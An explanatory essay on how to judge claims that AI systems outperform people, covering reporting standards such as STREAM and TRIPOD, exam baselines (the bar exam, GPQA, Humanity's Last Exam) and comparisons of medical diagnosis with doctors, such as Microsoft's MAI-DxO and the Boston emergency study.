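Developers make many claims about their newest models in the reports they publish at release. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, compared three of these reports with *STREAM (ChemBio)*, the reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological capabilities. The three were OpenAI's report on o3, Anthropic's on Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's on Gemini 2.5 Pro, all from spring 2025 and among the most detailed at the time.

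Of the 23 criteria in the comparison, 16 were partly met by at least one report, and the other seven were met by none. Individual tests met fewer criteria. One test in OpenAI's report met 11 of 20 applicable criteria at least partly, and another met 8 of 22. No test in Anthropic's report met more than 11 of 23, and none in Google's met more than 5 of 19. All three companies left out example questions, full details of elicitation (the prompts, tools and computing time used to draw out what a model can do), and a concrete statement of what results would have changed their conclusions.

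Google compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models. When Reed and colleagues added expert scores from other publications, the model outscored the experts on three of the six tests and plausibly matched them on the other three. One of those comparisons was unfair to the experts, who had taken a harder version of the test. Even so, the missing human baseline had made the model look less capable than it was, which in a safety report can hide a reason for concern. In the medical studies, weak human baselines usually made the AI look more capable than it was.

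The format of a test also affected whether it showed improvement between models. OpenAI used a version of a virology test with one correct option per question, and o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59%. When the test's developers later required models to pick every correct option, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%.

The audit covers only three reports on one kind of risk, and all three auditors had helped to write STREAM. They tried to limit subjectivity by having two people grade most tests separately and inviting the companies to object. The companies have since replaced all three models, and Reed and colleagues had the impression that reporting had been getting more detailed.

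### Clinical and AI reporting checklists

Medicine's reporting checklists grew out of similar audits. *Protocol for development of a reporting guideline (TRIPOD-AI)* recounts that numerous reviews had found key information missing from studies of clinical prediction models, so in 2015 researchers published TRIPOD, a 22-item checklist. In *TRIPOD+AI statement*, Collins, Moons and colleagues (2024) updated it to cover machine learning. STARD-AI does the same for studies of diagnostic accuracy, and CONSORT-AI for randomised trials of AI systems.

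STREAM is closer to these than anything else in general AI evaluation, but its emphasis is different:

| Subject | STARD 2015 and TRIPOD+AI | STREAM |
|---|---|---|
| Sample size | The number and how researchers arrived at it | The number of test questions and of human participants |
| Registration | Registry details | Whether the developer registered its interpretation of the results in advance |
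| Study protocol | Where to find it | No item |
| People compared with the AI | No dedicated items on recruitment or pay | Qualifications, recruitment, time allowed, resources and incentives |
| Differences between the human and AI tests | No dedicated item | Required for full credit |

STREAM's items on people are more thorough than TRIPOD's. TRIPOD covers models that predict a patient's diagnosis or outcome, and there may be no human to compare such a model with. STREAM also requires developers who have no human baseline to explain why and to provide another point of comparison.

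The clinical lists cover planning better than STREAM does. STREAM says researchers should ideally calculate how many people a baseline needs, but none of its criteria requires this. A developer that tested only three experts would meet the criterion on participants if it described them fully.

AI evaluation has no real counterpart to study registration either. In medicine, researchers can enter a study in a public registry before it starts, so that others can later see whether they changed the main outcome or never published. STREAM includes a criterion on whether developers fixed their score thresholds before testing, since doing so makes it harder to explain away an awkward result. But this criterion can't reveal a test that a developer ran and left out of the report.

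### What checklists can fix

A checklist works best for omissions that are easy to fix. Reed and colleagues note that developers could fill several gaps by copying the number of questions or the experts' scores from a benchmark's original paper. With that information, a reader can at least see that a baseline consists of three people.

Better reporting can't add more people to a study or make an artificial task realistic. *STREAM (ChemBio)* states that a report can meet its standard even if the evaluation is badly flawed, as long as outsiders have enough information to notice the flaws. A high score for reporting is therefore no evidence that a claim of human-level performance is true.

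Evidence on whether checklists change practice is mixed. McGenity, Bossuyt and Treanor (2022), in *Reporting of Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Pathology Abstracts*, cite evidence that guidelines can make reporting more complete, especially where researchers know about them. Yet six years after TRIPOD, *Reporting of prognostic clinical prediction models based on machine learning methods*, a review of cancer studies, concluded that reporting still needed to improve. The audit of model reports can't show whether STREAM made a difference, because all three reports came out before it.

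AI conferences have had their own checklists since 2019, but the median paper on long texts still reported only seven of 20 details. A likely reason, which Mei and colleagues point out, is that authors fill in the checklists themselves and reviewers rarely check the answers. Checking the answers would probably improve reporting more than adding items would.

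## Exams and question sets with a human score attached

Exams are the easiest way to compare AI with people. A computer can mark thousands of answers against a key within minutes, and a human score often exists already because people took the exam for other reasons. But researchers who use an existing score have little control over who took the exam, what they could look up or how hard they tried.

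### How a human baseline becomes weak

A human baseline can be weak in at least six ways, and most of them make the AI look better than it is.

| Fault | What happens | Usual effect on the comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Borrowed score | Researchers take the human score from another study, with different questions or rules | Can favour either side |
| Wrong population | The people tested are not the people named in the claim | Favours the AI if they are weaker than the group named, and the humans if they are stronger |
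| Low pay or effort | People hurry, or have no reason to aim for a high score | Favours the AI |
| No usual tools | Professionals work without the references and software they normally use | Favours the AI |
| Specialists outside their field | A heart specialist answers questions about skin disease | Favours the AI |
| Average against best run | Researchers compare the mean of all the people with the model's best attempt | Favours the AI |

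Comparing a model's best run with the human mean can favor the model more than readers might expect. If a model's score varies between runs with a standard deviation of 3 points, the best of ten runs will be about 4.6 points above the model's average, while the human mean gets no similar increase. Reporting the best run makes sense when developers want to know whether a model could do something dangerous, because a determined user can also try ten times. But then they should let the human participants try more than once too. *STREAM (ChemBio)* requires developers to justify their summary of the human scores only if it is neither the mean nor the measure they used for the model. A developer could therefore report a human mean beside a model's best run without justifying the choice, although the same criterion requires it to report differences between the human and model tests.

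What matters for any particular claim is whether the fault could be as large as the gap between the AI and the people.

### GPT-4 and the bar exam

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) put GPT-4's score on the Uniform Bar Exam, which many US states use to license lawyers, at 298 out of 400, or about the 90th percentile. The previous model, GPT-3.5, had scored 213, or about the 10th percentile. The press and legal scholars widely repeated the 90th-percentile figure.

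Half of the marks come from 200 multiple-choice questions and half from six essays and two practical exercises. GPT-4 scored 158 out of 200 on the multiple-choice half and 140 on the written half.

Martínez (2024), in *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance*, tried to trace the percentile OpenAI reported for GPT-4. The organisation that writes the exam doesn't publish percentiles, and OpenAI cited no source. The figure fits a chart for the February 2019 exam in Illinois, where 300 points was the 90th percentile. But most people who sit the exam in February have already failed it in July. In Illinois in February 2021, 426 of the 710 candidates were repeating it. Repeaters also do much worse. Two years later, 35% of them passed, compared with 62% of first-time candidates.

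Martínez then kept GPT-4's score the same and changed the comparison group:

| Comparison group | Whole exam | Multiple choice | Essays and practical exercises |
|---|---|---|---|
| February candidates, Illinois | about 90th | 95th | 69th |
| July candidates, Illinois | 68th | 86th | 48th |
| First-time candidates | 62nd | 79th | 42nd |
| Candidates who passed | 45th | 69th | 15th |

The last two rows are estimates, because nobody publishes the full distribution of first-time scores. Martínez assumed a bell curve with a mean of 287.6, taken from official data, and worked out its spread from New York's pass rate. GPT-4's 298 is about 0.3 standard deviations above that mean, which is the 62nd percentile. To compare the model with people who became lawyers, Martínez removed everyone below 270, the most common pass mark. That is 31% of first-time candidates. GPT-4 beat 62% of all first-time candidates,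 so it beat 31 of every 69 who passed, or 45%. (The paper's abstract gives the 48th percentile, which is what its own conversion chart shows for a score of 300.)

The 15th percentile for written work is probably a few points too low, because Martínez removed every written score below 135, and some candidates pass with weaker essays by doing well on the multiple-choice questions. Even so, the model scored well below the typical new lawyer on the written half of the exam, which most resembles a lawyer's work.

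There are also doubts about the essay score of 140. Official graders train on a set of 30 essays, follow a detailed marking guide and don't know whose work they are reading. The researchers who ran GPT-4's exam graded its essays themselves, without reporting a marking guide. They compared the essays with "representative good answers" from Maryland, whose marks are unknown. It is somewhat reassuring that independent lawyers who then graded blinded samples gave the same marks or higher. But if the true score were only nine points lower, the essays would fall from the 42nd percentile of first-time candidates to the 24th.

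Martínez did reproduce the multiple-choice result almost exactly, with 75.6% correct against the original 75.7%. The wording of the prompt mattered more than any flaw in the original method. GPT-4 got 70.9% right when simply asked to answer the question, and 79.5% when given careful instructions and worked examples. Among candidates who passed, those scores correspond to the 48th and 82nd percentiles. Choosing the better prompt isn't necessarily unfair, since human candidates also practise on sample questions, but a percentile means little unless the report states which prompt produced it.

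Two more faults from the first table apply. People take the exam without books, while a model has already learned much of the legal material in training, so Martínez describes GPT-4 as effectively taking it open-book. Candidates also have little reason to aim far above the pass mark, because a higher score makes no difference to whether states license them.

VnExpress' *Stellar or so-so?* reports that the researchers who ran the exam reject Martínez's conclusion. Their own paper mentioned the percentile only in a footnote and focused on whether GPT-4 had passed. The claim that GPT-4 beat 90% of lawyers was not sound in 2023, but the claim that it passed the bar exam was, because it scored 28 points above the usual pass mark and only a very large grading error would reverse that result.

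GPT-4 is several generations old. Its successors have improved so much on other difficult exams that a current model would very probably beat most people in any comparison group, including newly qualified lawyers, on the multiple-choice half. Performance on the written half is harder to predict from other tests, and a convincing result would need trained graders who don't know which essays the model wrote.

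### GPQA and its 65%

GPQA is a set of 448 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, each with four options, so guessing would give 25%. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) summarises the human scores that GPQA's makers collected. Experts who held or were studying for a PhD in the relevant field got 65% right, or 74% after discounting mistakes they later recognised. Skilled people from outside the field got 34%, even though they spent more than half an hour on average with unrestricted internet access.

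This is a better baseline than most, because the experts worked in their own broad field and the outsiders' low score shows that the answers were not easy to look up. But developers usually report results on GPQA Diamond, a subset of 198 questions chosen because both expert checkers had answered them correctly and most of the outsiders had answered them wrongly.

GPQA Diamond's questions were selected because experts got them right, which makes the human score hard to carry over from the full set. Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark*, a results page from a benchmarking firm, reports that PhD experts achieve 65% on the subset, but that is their score on the full set. The same experts must do better on Diamond, and LabIndex, a third-party catalogue of benchmarks, lists their accuracy there as 81.3%. (If both experts had to be right every time, the figure would be 100%, so the makers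 must have allowed exceptions.) Neither number is a good estimate of how a new group of experts would do on Diamond, because the full set is harder and the 81.3% is inflated by the removal of most of the questions the original experts missed.

Reusing the original experts' score makes the AI's lead look larger, but it can't account for all of the lead. GPT-4 scored 39% on Diamond when GPQA came out. By the autumn of 2026, Artificial Analysis had measured GPT-6 Astra at 96.3%, which is 31 points above one human score and 15 above the other. A new panel of experts would have to score far higher than the original one to match that.

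Higher scores would add little to this comparison, though. Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond*, another independent results page, listed several models at about 95% on 1 September 2026, and Vals AI had stopped testing new ones because scores had no room left to rise. The test has 198 questions, so a one-point lead is about two questions. LabIndex also cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that about 8% of the questions may be invalid. If that is right, a model that solved every valid question and guessed on the rest would score about 94%. A higher score could mean that fewer questions are invalid, that models can predict which answer the writer of a faulty question had in mind, or that some of the questions and answers were in the training data.

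### Humanity's Last Exam and its answer key

After models had passed 90% on older tests, the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI built a much harder one. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) contains 2,500 questions from specialists in mathematics, the sciences and the humanities. The organisers kept questions that leading models of the time got wrong, and OpenAI's o1 scored 8% on the finished exam.

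The exam often appears in claims about expert-level AI, but Phan and colleagues report no score for people who sat it. That leaves two informal human standards. The question writers' implied score is close to 100%, because each writer ought to get their own question right. A single expert would presumably fail most of the exam, because nobody specializes in every subject on it. A model that gets 70% is below the writers' implied score but far above what a single expert would presumably get.

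Keeping only the questions that models fail also raises the share with wrong official answers, because a model will usually "fail" a question if its official answer is wrong. Suppose writers draft 1,000 questions, 50 of them with wrong official answers, and models can solve 80% of the other 950. Filtering removes 760 sound questions and keeps 190, along with all 50 faulty ones. The share with wrong answers rises from 5% to 21%.

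Several teams have tried to measure the actual share:

- Phan and colleagues estimated that experts disagreed with 15.4% of the answers, and about 18% in biology, chemistry and health.
- FutureHouse, which builds AI tools for searching scientific literature, found that published research conflicted with about 29% of the answers in biology and chemistry. The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* adds that the exam's reviewers had spent only a few minutes on each question and did not have to check the answer fully.
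- *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) reports that 16 of 99 physics questions had answers that were incorrect or physically impossible. With so few questions, the true share for questions of that type could be anywhere from about 10% to 25%.

The estimates differ partly because the teams used different criteria for errors. An answer can conflict with one published paper and still be right, so 29% may overstate the share of wrong answers. About 15% to 20% seems a reasonable guess for the science questions.

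*HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026), by a team at the Chinese technology company Alibaba, checked the whole exam. The team confirmed 668 questions as they stood, revised 1,143 and could not settle the other 689. They also checked the explanations that accompany the answers, so not every revised question had a wrong answer. Eight models scored 7 to 10 points higher on the corrected version, and 30 to 40 points higher on the questions where the problem or its answer had been wrong. The errors had therefore made the models look weaker than they were. The gains may be slightly too large, because the team used models' attempts at the questions to help identify doubtful ones and propose repairs, which could pull the corrected answers towards answers that models tend to give.

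Errors in the answer key also limit scores. If 15% of the key is wrong, someone who solves every problem correctly will score only about 85%. The exam's makers have since issued a refined 1,000-question version, HLE-Diamond. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes it as half reasoning and half knowledge, and the firm tests models on it without tools. The firm includes it in its current index of model performance, which suggests that models still have room to improve on it.

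### Virologists on their own specialties

A test that covers a whole discipline is unfair to specialists. A virologist might get 60% of questions right in their own specialty and 20% elsewhere. On a test spread evenly over ten specialties, that virologist would score 24%. A model that gets 40% in every specialty would score 16 points higher overall, but anyone with a question in the virologist's specialty would do better to ask the virologist.

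The Virology Capabilities Test (2025) avoids this problem. It asks about practical laboratory methods and troubleshooting, and leaves out explicitly hazardous material. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which presents results for a newer model, virology experts wrote and reviewed the questions, and the human score comes from experts who answered question sets matched to their own specialties. The test therefore compares the model with the kind of person one would consult.

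A win over experts answering questions in their own specialties is therefore much harder to dismiss. The broad comparison, which tests experts across all specialties, is still useful because a model that is fairly good at everything may be more helpful than a specialist who is excellent at one thing. But it can make a mediocre model look better than any expert, a problem the matched comparison avoids. The matched comparison also suits safety decisions better, because a developer wants to know whether its model can replace scarce expert advice, and beating specialists outside their own fields is no evidence that it can.

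Matching takes more care because each expert answers different questions, and some sets may be harder than others. The fairest method is to score the model on each expert's set and compare the two scores. It's also easy to compare human and model scores that come from different sets of questions. Of the 279 questions in the full test, 172 need images, and the Beam evaluation used only the other 107. Its report warns against treating the result as a score on the full test. The same warning applies to comparing a text-only result with the experts' average for the full test.

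Even a perfectly fair win on this test would be evidence only of practical virology knowledge, which is what the Beam report says the test measures. Knowing how to fix a failed procedure is different from having the manual skill to carry it out. Finding out whether a model's advice helps a novice in a real laboratory would take a randomised trial.

### Why winning the exam is not doing the job

A model that outscores humans in a fair comparison on a closed question set has shown that it has the knowledge and reasoning to answer questions of that kind, which is a substantial achievement. Phan and colleagues say that a high score on their own exam would show expert-level performance on questions with definite, checkable answers, but wouldn't by itself show that a model could do research independently.

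States can rely on the bar exam to license lawyers because, although it tests a small part of the job, a person's result can predict the rest fairly well. Candidates have usually spent years at law school, and in people the relevant abilities tend to come together. Someone who can recall the rules of evidence can normally also follow a client's story and notice when a document is missing. Nobody has shown that exam results predict an AI's performance on the rest of the job in the same way.

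GPT-4's bar exam results suggest that doing well on one kind of task doesn't always predict doing well on another. Martínez expects people's scores on the two halves of the exam to be closely related, so a candidate at the 86th percentile in multiple choice would normally write better essays than most. GPT-4 was at the 86th percentile of July candidates in multiple choice but the 48th in written work. If a score on one half of the exam can fail to predict the score on the other, an exam score could easily fail to predict performance in legal practice.

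The Uniform Bar Exam also differs from legal practice in content. It covers general principles rather than the law of any particular state, and practising lawyers don't answer multiple-choice questions. *Caveat Lector* (2024), an article on language models in legal practice, found it impressive that GPT-4 could draft memos about complicated invented cases, but concluded that a pass is weak evidence of how a model would handle real legal problems. An exam question supplies the relevant facts and is sure to have an answer, whereas a practising lawyer often has to work out what the question is and may learn a crucial fact only by asking for it.

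The same model can score much lower on some newer tests that are closer to office work. On 4 September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) dropped GPQA Diamond from its main index and added GDP.pdf, a set of 100 tasks based on long professional documents. GPT-6 Astra, which scored 96.3% on GPQA Diamond, led the new test with 33.2%.

That drop exaggerates the difference. A GDP.pdf answer counts only if it meets all of the criteria for its task, and each task has about 13. A model that met each criterion 92% of the time, independently of the others, would pass only about a third of the tasks. The published result also doesn't include a human score, and professionals working under the same rule would fail some tasks too. So we can't conclude from the 33.2% that GPT-6 Astra is worse than the people who do this work, or from the 96.3% that it is better.

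## Studies that give AI and doctors the same past cases

Researchers can test AI and doctors on something closer to real work than an exam by giving both the same past cases, with diagnoses that are already known. Neither side gets easier patients, and wrong answers harm no one. Two of the most widely reported medical AI results of 2026 came from retrospective studies of this kind, both published in *Science*. The AI did better than the doctors in both studies. The size of its lead depended a lot on which cases the researchers chose and what they let the doctors use.

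### Microsoft's simulated consultations

Dominic King, the doctor who runs Microsoft AI's health unit, told Reuters what was wrong with the usual tests: "No patient ever came to see me with a nice summary." His team built a benchmark that withholds the summary. Nori, Daswani and colleagues (2025), in *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, took 304 teaching cases that the *New England Journal of Medicine* published between 2017 and 2025. They used consecutive cases, so they couldn't pick ones that suited the AI. Each case became a simulated consultation:

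1. The AI or the doctor reads two or three sentences about the patient.
2. They ask questions or order specific tests. A language model called the gatekeeper, which has the whole case file, reveals only what they ask for.
3. When ready, they commit to one diagnosis.
4. A second language model, the judge, scores that diagnosis from 1 to 5 against the published one. A 4 or 5 counts as correct, because the patient's treatment would be largely the same.
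5. Software adds up the estimated cost of the visits and tests.

Microsoft's own entry, MAI-DxO (Microsoft AI Diagnostic Orchestrator), is a set of procedures that makes an existing language model play a panel of five doctors. One keeps a ranked list of possible diagnoses, one chooses tests, one argues against the leading diagnosis, one watches costs and one checks for mistakes.

| | Correct diagnoses | Estimated cost per case |
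|---|---|---|
| Doctors (56 newest cases only) | 19.9% | $2,963 |
| GPT-4o alone | 49.3% | $2,745 |
| o3 alone | 78.6% | $7,850 |
| MAI-DxO with o3, limited budget | 79.9% | $2,396 |
| MAI-DxO with o3, no budget limit | 81.9% | $4,735 |
| MAI-DxO with o3, several panels combined | 85.5% | $7,184 |

Most of the lead over the doctors came from o3, an OpenAI model that anyone could use at the time. It was already about 59 points ahead without Microsoft's procedures, which added one to seven points, depending on the version. With no budget limit, the gain of about three points was not statistically significant, but the cost saving was. Сизов (2026), in *Microsoft каже, що їхній штучний інтелект перевершує діагностику лікарів у складних випадках*, likewise attributes much of the improvement in the later journal version to stronger underlying models.

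The human baseline was 21 doctors from the US and the UK with a median of 12 years' experience. Seventeen worked in primary care and four were hospital generalists. Nori and colleagues barred them from search engines, AI and other online medical sources, because the original cases are online and a search could have turned up the answer. The ban was reasonable, but it left the doctors without the tools they normally use. The team also asked them to complete as many cases as possible, which may have encouraged them to hurry. The doctors spent an average of 11.8 minutes per case, and the best of them got 41% right.

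MAI-DxO with o3 got 83.9% of the 56 newest cases right, making it 4.2 times as accurate as the average doctor on the same cases. The 85.5% figure covers all 304 cases, while the doctors saw only those 56, but the two scores are so close that this mismatch matters little. Most of the 56 also came out after the models' training data ended, so memorised answers are unlikely to explain the result.

Using language models to run and mark the test raises other doubts. The judge was o3, the same model that powered MAI-DxO, so it might have favoured answers like its own. To check, doctors on the team regraded 112 diagnoses. The result was fairly reassuring, because they disagreed with the judge on five and thought it had been too strict in four of those.

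The gatekeeper is harder to assess. When someone asked for a finding that the published case didn't include, it invented a realistic one, because answering "not available" would have revealed that the request didn't lead towards the diagnosis. Doctors reviewed 508 of its responses, flagged eight as possible problems and found none that gave away the diagnosis. But Nori and colleagues published a transcript in which an answer marked as synthetic states that specialists had confirmed central diabetes insipidus, a rare hormone disorder. That detail could narrow the possible diagnoses considerably. A doctor who asked the same question could have received the same help, so the invented findings don't obviously favour AI, but they make the test less like the real patient's case.

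Conclusions about everyday use are also limited because none of the 304 patients was healthy or had a harmless complaint, so Nori and colleagues could not measure false positives. Suppose one patient in 1,000 has a certain rare disease. A system that never misses it, but also suggests it for 2% of everyone else, would send about 20 people for unnecessary tests for each real case it finds. This tendency could go unnoticed on a benchmark made only of serious diseases.

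### How a ratio of 4.3 became 1.7

Microsoft AI's *The Path to Medical Superintelligence*, the company's announcement of the 2025 preprint, put the system's accuracy at more than four times the doctors'. The journal version appeared on 22 October 2026 with two important additions. Some doctors could now use reference materials, and there was a second set of cases from emergency departments. Yildirim (2026), in *Microsoft Says Its New AI Is More Than Twice as Good*, gives the new scores, from which the ratios follow:

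| Comparison | AI | Doctors | Ratio | AI's lead in points | Ratio if the AI were perfect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preprint, teaching cases, no references | 85.5% | 19.9% | 4.3 | 66 | 5.0 |
| Journal, teaching cases, no references | 83.2% | about 22% | 3.8 | 61 | 4.5 |
| Journal, teaching cases, with references | 83.2% | 36.1% | 2.3 | 47 | 2.8 |
| Journal, emergency cases | 80.3% | 46.8% | 1.7 | 34 | 2.1 |

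Nearly all of the fall came from the doctors scoring higher. Between the first row and the third, the drop from 4.3 to 2.3 came from the doctors' accuracy rising by a factor of 1.81 and the AI's falling by a factor of only 1.03. In the drop from 2.3 to 1.7, the doctors' accuracy rose by a factor of 1.30 and the AI's fell by a factor of 1.04.

The slight drop from 85.5% to 83.2% doesn't mean the system got worse, because the higher figure was for the version that combined several panels, and the underlying model also changed. Yildirim reports that the journal version's strongest results used GPT-5 and further tests with GPT-5.5 showed improvements.

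A ratio is also a poor way to describe the lead, because its maximum depends on the doctors' accuracy. When they are right 46.8% of the time, even a perfect system can be only 2.1 times as accurate. The lead in percentage points is easier to interpret. It roughly halved, but on the emergency cases the AI still got 34 more patients per 100 right than the doctors did.

References raised the doctors' score by about 14 points. Some of that gain could have come from doctors finding the published case online, which the ban in the preprint was meant to prevent. If so, the 36.1% would overstate how well doctors do with ordinary references, and the AI's real lead over them would be larger than 47 points.

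The last row is the closest to ordinary practice, since EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) describes the emergency set as more typical cases. The doctors did better on this set than on the teaching cases and the AI did slightly worse, which suggests that different things make a case hard for each. A rare disease is hard for a generalist who has never seen it but may be easy for a model trained on thousands of case reports. In an ordinary emergency record, much of the difficulty may come from missing or ambiguous information, where that training helps less. A benchmark made of rare diseases therefore probably widens the gap in the AI's favour.

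News reports used different comparisons. The headline of International Business Times' *A New Microsoft AI Diagnosed 83% Of Complex Medical Cases* (2026) included the 36% scored by doctors with references, which is the fairer of the two comparisons on the teaching cases. In South Korea, a subheading in 박's *의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개* (2026) described the system as 3.7 times as accurate as doctors in rare diseases and emergencies. That ratio comes from the teaching cases and compares the system with doctors who had no references. The article gives the ratio for emergencies as 1.7.

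References did not solve the problem of which doctors the system was compared with. Hospitals usually send patients with baffling illnesses to specialists or discuss them in teams, but Microsoft tested the system only against individual generalists. In the preprint, Nori and colleagues wrote of "superhuman performance" and partly explained it by noting that no single doctor could be expected to master the full range of these cases. They asked whether a whole hospital team might be the right comparison. In the journal version, according to Yildirim, the researchers expect the gap to be narrower against specialists, but how much narrower is unknown because the study has no data on it.

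For some patients, the generalist is the right comparison. Someone with an unusual disease in a remote area may see only a family doctor for months, and a 47-point lead over generalists could matter a great deal to that patient. The result supports claims about that situation much better than claims about large teaching hospitals.

Microsoft's next step is a prospective study at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. EconoTimes reports that patients are expected to interact with MAI-DxO themselves, and that researchers will compare its assessments with those physicians make independently. Such a study would include people with minor complaints, so it could measure false alarms for the first time.

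### Six experiments in Boston

The same hospital supplied the 76 emergency patients in Brodeur and colleagues' April 2026 study. The study's other five experiments used written cases, and the doctors' scores in those came largely from earlier studies that had used the same cases.

The results of the written experiments varied more than the coverage suggested. Raters gave the model full marks for its clinical reasoning on 78 of 80 answers to training cases, compared with 28 of 80 for attending physicians. On five cases about managing patients, it scored more than 40 points higher than physicians with conventional resources. But it was no better than the older GPT-4 at estimating the probability of a disease, and it was not significantly better than doctors at listing the dangerous conditions that nobody should overlook when a patient first arrives.

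That last result matters for emergency care, where ruling out a heart attack can be more urgent than naming the exact illness. It also limits what can be concluded from the training cases. Nori and colleagues point out that the publisher designed these cases to help people still learning medicine, and that they are easier than the journal's published puzzles.

In the emergency experiment, the model scored 67.1% when patients arrived, against 55.3% and 50.0% for the two internists. Its lead over the better internist was nine of the 76 patients. When patients were admitted, the model scored about 82%, against 79% and 70%, and its lead over the better internist had shrunk to two patients.

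So the model's advantage was largest when the records contained the least information. A plausible explanation is that making a good list of diagnoses from a few lines of notes depends mostly on remembering many possibilities, which language models do well. Test results narrow the possibilities, so that kind of memory then matters less. The records are also more helpful by admission because they contain the results of tests that the treating doctors chose to order. In this experiment the model and the internists interpreted an investigation that other people had carried out, while in Microsoft's benchmark each side had to conduct its own.

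Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026) illustrates the study with a lupus patient whose case the model got right. "Real-world" is fair in that the records were real, but the model had no part in anyone's care. The headline of Angelo's *A Harvard study just found AI can now out-diagnose physicians* (2026) included the words "already at the ceiling". That phrase might suit the training cases, where the model had almost full marks, but it doesn't suit the emergency patients, because the model missed the diagnosis in a third of them on arrival.

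Gustavo Carneiro's objection to the phrase "emergency room decisions" applies mainly to the press release, since the paper itself makes a similar point. A separate weakness is that both doctors were internists, so the study did not measure how emergency physicians would have done. They might have scored lower on the final diagnosis, which is often an internist's job, and higher on spotting immediate danger.

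### Why the mix of cases matters

Researchers who study a rare disease have a practical reason to use an enriched test set. If one patient in 100 has the disease, they need about 10,000 ordinary patients to get 100 positive cases. Collecting 100 positive and 127 negative cases gives them almost as good an estimate of sensitivity with far less work. But results from the enriched set can be very misleading about how likely a patient who tests positive is to have the disease.

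Suppose an AI system has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 90%. Here is what happens among 1,000 people in a test set where 44% have the disease, and among 1,000 in a clinic where 1% do:

| | Test set (44% ill) | Clinic (1% ill) |
|---|---|---|
| People with the disease | 440 | 10 |
| Correctly flagged | 396 | 9 |
| People without the disease | 560 | 990 |
| Wrongly flagged | 56 | 99 |
| All people flagged | 452 | 108 |
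| Share of flagged people who are ill | 88% | 8% |

In both columns, the system catches nine in ten of the ill and clears nine in ten of the healthy. But the clinic has so many more healthy people that the 10% it wrongly flags far outnumber the patients who are ill. A doctor who trusted the 88% there would be wrong about more than nine in ten flagged patients.

This is a serious problem in breast screening, where under 1% of women have cancer, but the small laboratory studies reviewed by Freeman and colleagues used test sets in which 40% to 74% did. The system could still be useful for deciding who needs no further attention, since 891 of the 892 people it clears in the clinic column are healthy.

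If the test set and the clinic differ only in the proportion of people who are ill, anyone can correct the calculation by putting the clinic's own rate into the table. The correction fails when the test set also contains a different kind of illness, because sensitivity then changes too.

A system that detects 95% of advanced tumours but only 55% of early ones would have a sensitivity of 87% in a test set where 80% of the tumours are advanced. In a screening programme where 30% are advanced, its sensitivity would be 67%. Specificity similarly depends on which people without cancer are included. Telling a cancer from normal tissue is easier than telling it from a scar or a benign lump, so a test set without scars and benign lumps makes a system look better than it will be in a clinic.

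Doctors' accuracy also depends on the mix of cases, so a comparison on the same cases is fair for that set of patients but may not hold for others. If early tumours are harder for the AI than for radiologists, a set with mostly advanced tumours can show the AI ahead when it would be behind in ordinary screening. In Microsoft's two sets of cases, the size of the AI's lead changed with the mix, though the AI was ahead in both.

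Readers need separate scores for easy and hard cases, or for early and late disease, to judge whether a result will hold in another clinic. An overall accuracy figure isn't enough, even if it covers many patients.

### Radiologists in the laboratory and in the clinic

Even a representative set of past cases can misstate how well doctors do at work, because of the laboratory effect that Freeman and colleagues described. Gur, Bandos and colleagues (2008) measured this effect in *The "Laboratory" Effect*. Nine experienced radiologists read mammograms they had already read in the clinic, mixed with others they had never seen. The researchers compared each radiologist's decisions in the experiment with the decisions that radiologist had made in the clinic.

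On average, the radiologists did significantly better in the clinic than in the experiment, and they differed less from one another. So an experiment can distort a human baseline by lowering the average and by making doctors seem less consistent than they are.

One likely cause is that radiologists know an experimental set contains many cancers and that a false alarm will not frighten a real woman or use up a real appointment. They may therefore flag more images. Boredom and haste could also contribute. An AI system produces the same output from the same image in either setting, so the effect lowers only the radiologists' measured performance.

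This gives some reason to think that the doctors in Microsoft's benchmark would do better with real patients. They were typing questions into a chat window, and no patient's care depended on their answers. But we can't infer from nine radiologists reading mammograms how large the effect is for a family doctor working through a difficult case. It would have to be very large to close a gap of 47 points, or even 34. In the Boston emergency study, where the AI's lead over the better internist was 12 points at arrival and three at admission, a much smaller effect could change the conclusion.

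The best remedy is to use the doctors' original decisions from the clinic as the human baseline, as the large Swedish breast screening studies did. The doctors made those decisions with their usual tools, and the decisions affected patients' care. But this baseline brings back the problem of cancers that the original doctors missed and never sent for biopsy. Randomised trials of mammography avoid both problems by using the AI in the screening service itself.

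### Accuracy at the next hospital

An AI may also be less accurate where someone wants to use it than its score in a study suggests. *External Validation of Deep Learning Algorithms for Radiologic Diagnosis* (Yu, Mohajer and Eng, 2022) covers 86 image-reading algorithms with reported accuracy on both their developers' own kind of data and data from elsewhere. Accuracy was lower on the data from elsewhere for 70 of them. On a scale from 0 to 1, it fell by at least 0.05 for 42 algorithms and by at least 0.10 for 21.

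Losses of that size can easily reverse a comparison with doctors. Suppose an algorithm scores 0.90 at the hospital that developed it and the radiologists there score 0.87. If the algorithm loses 0.05 at the next hospital and the radiologists there also score 0.87, the radiologists are ahead by 0.02. About half of the algorithms in the review lost at least 0.05. Yu and colleagues looked for features of a study that would predict a large loss and found none, so a hospital has to test a product on its own patients to find out how well it will perform there.

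These algorithms learned from a limited set of labelled images, often from a few hospitals. General language models learn from much more varied material and aren't trained for one hospital's scanner, so the same percentages probably don't apply to them. Their performance can still depend on local habits, such as the abbreviations in one hospital's notes or how much its nurses record when patients arrive.

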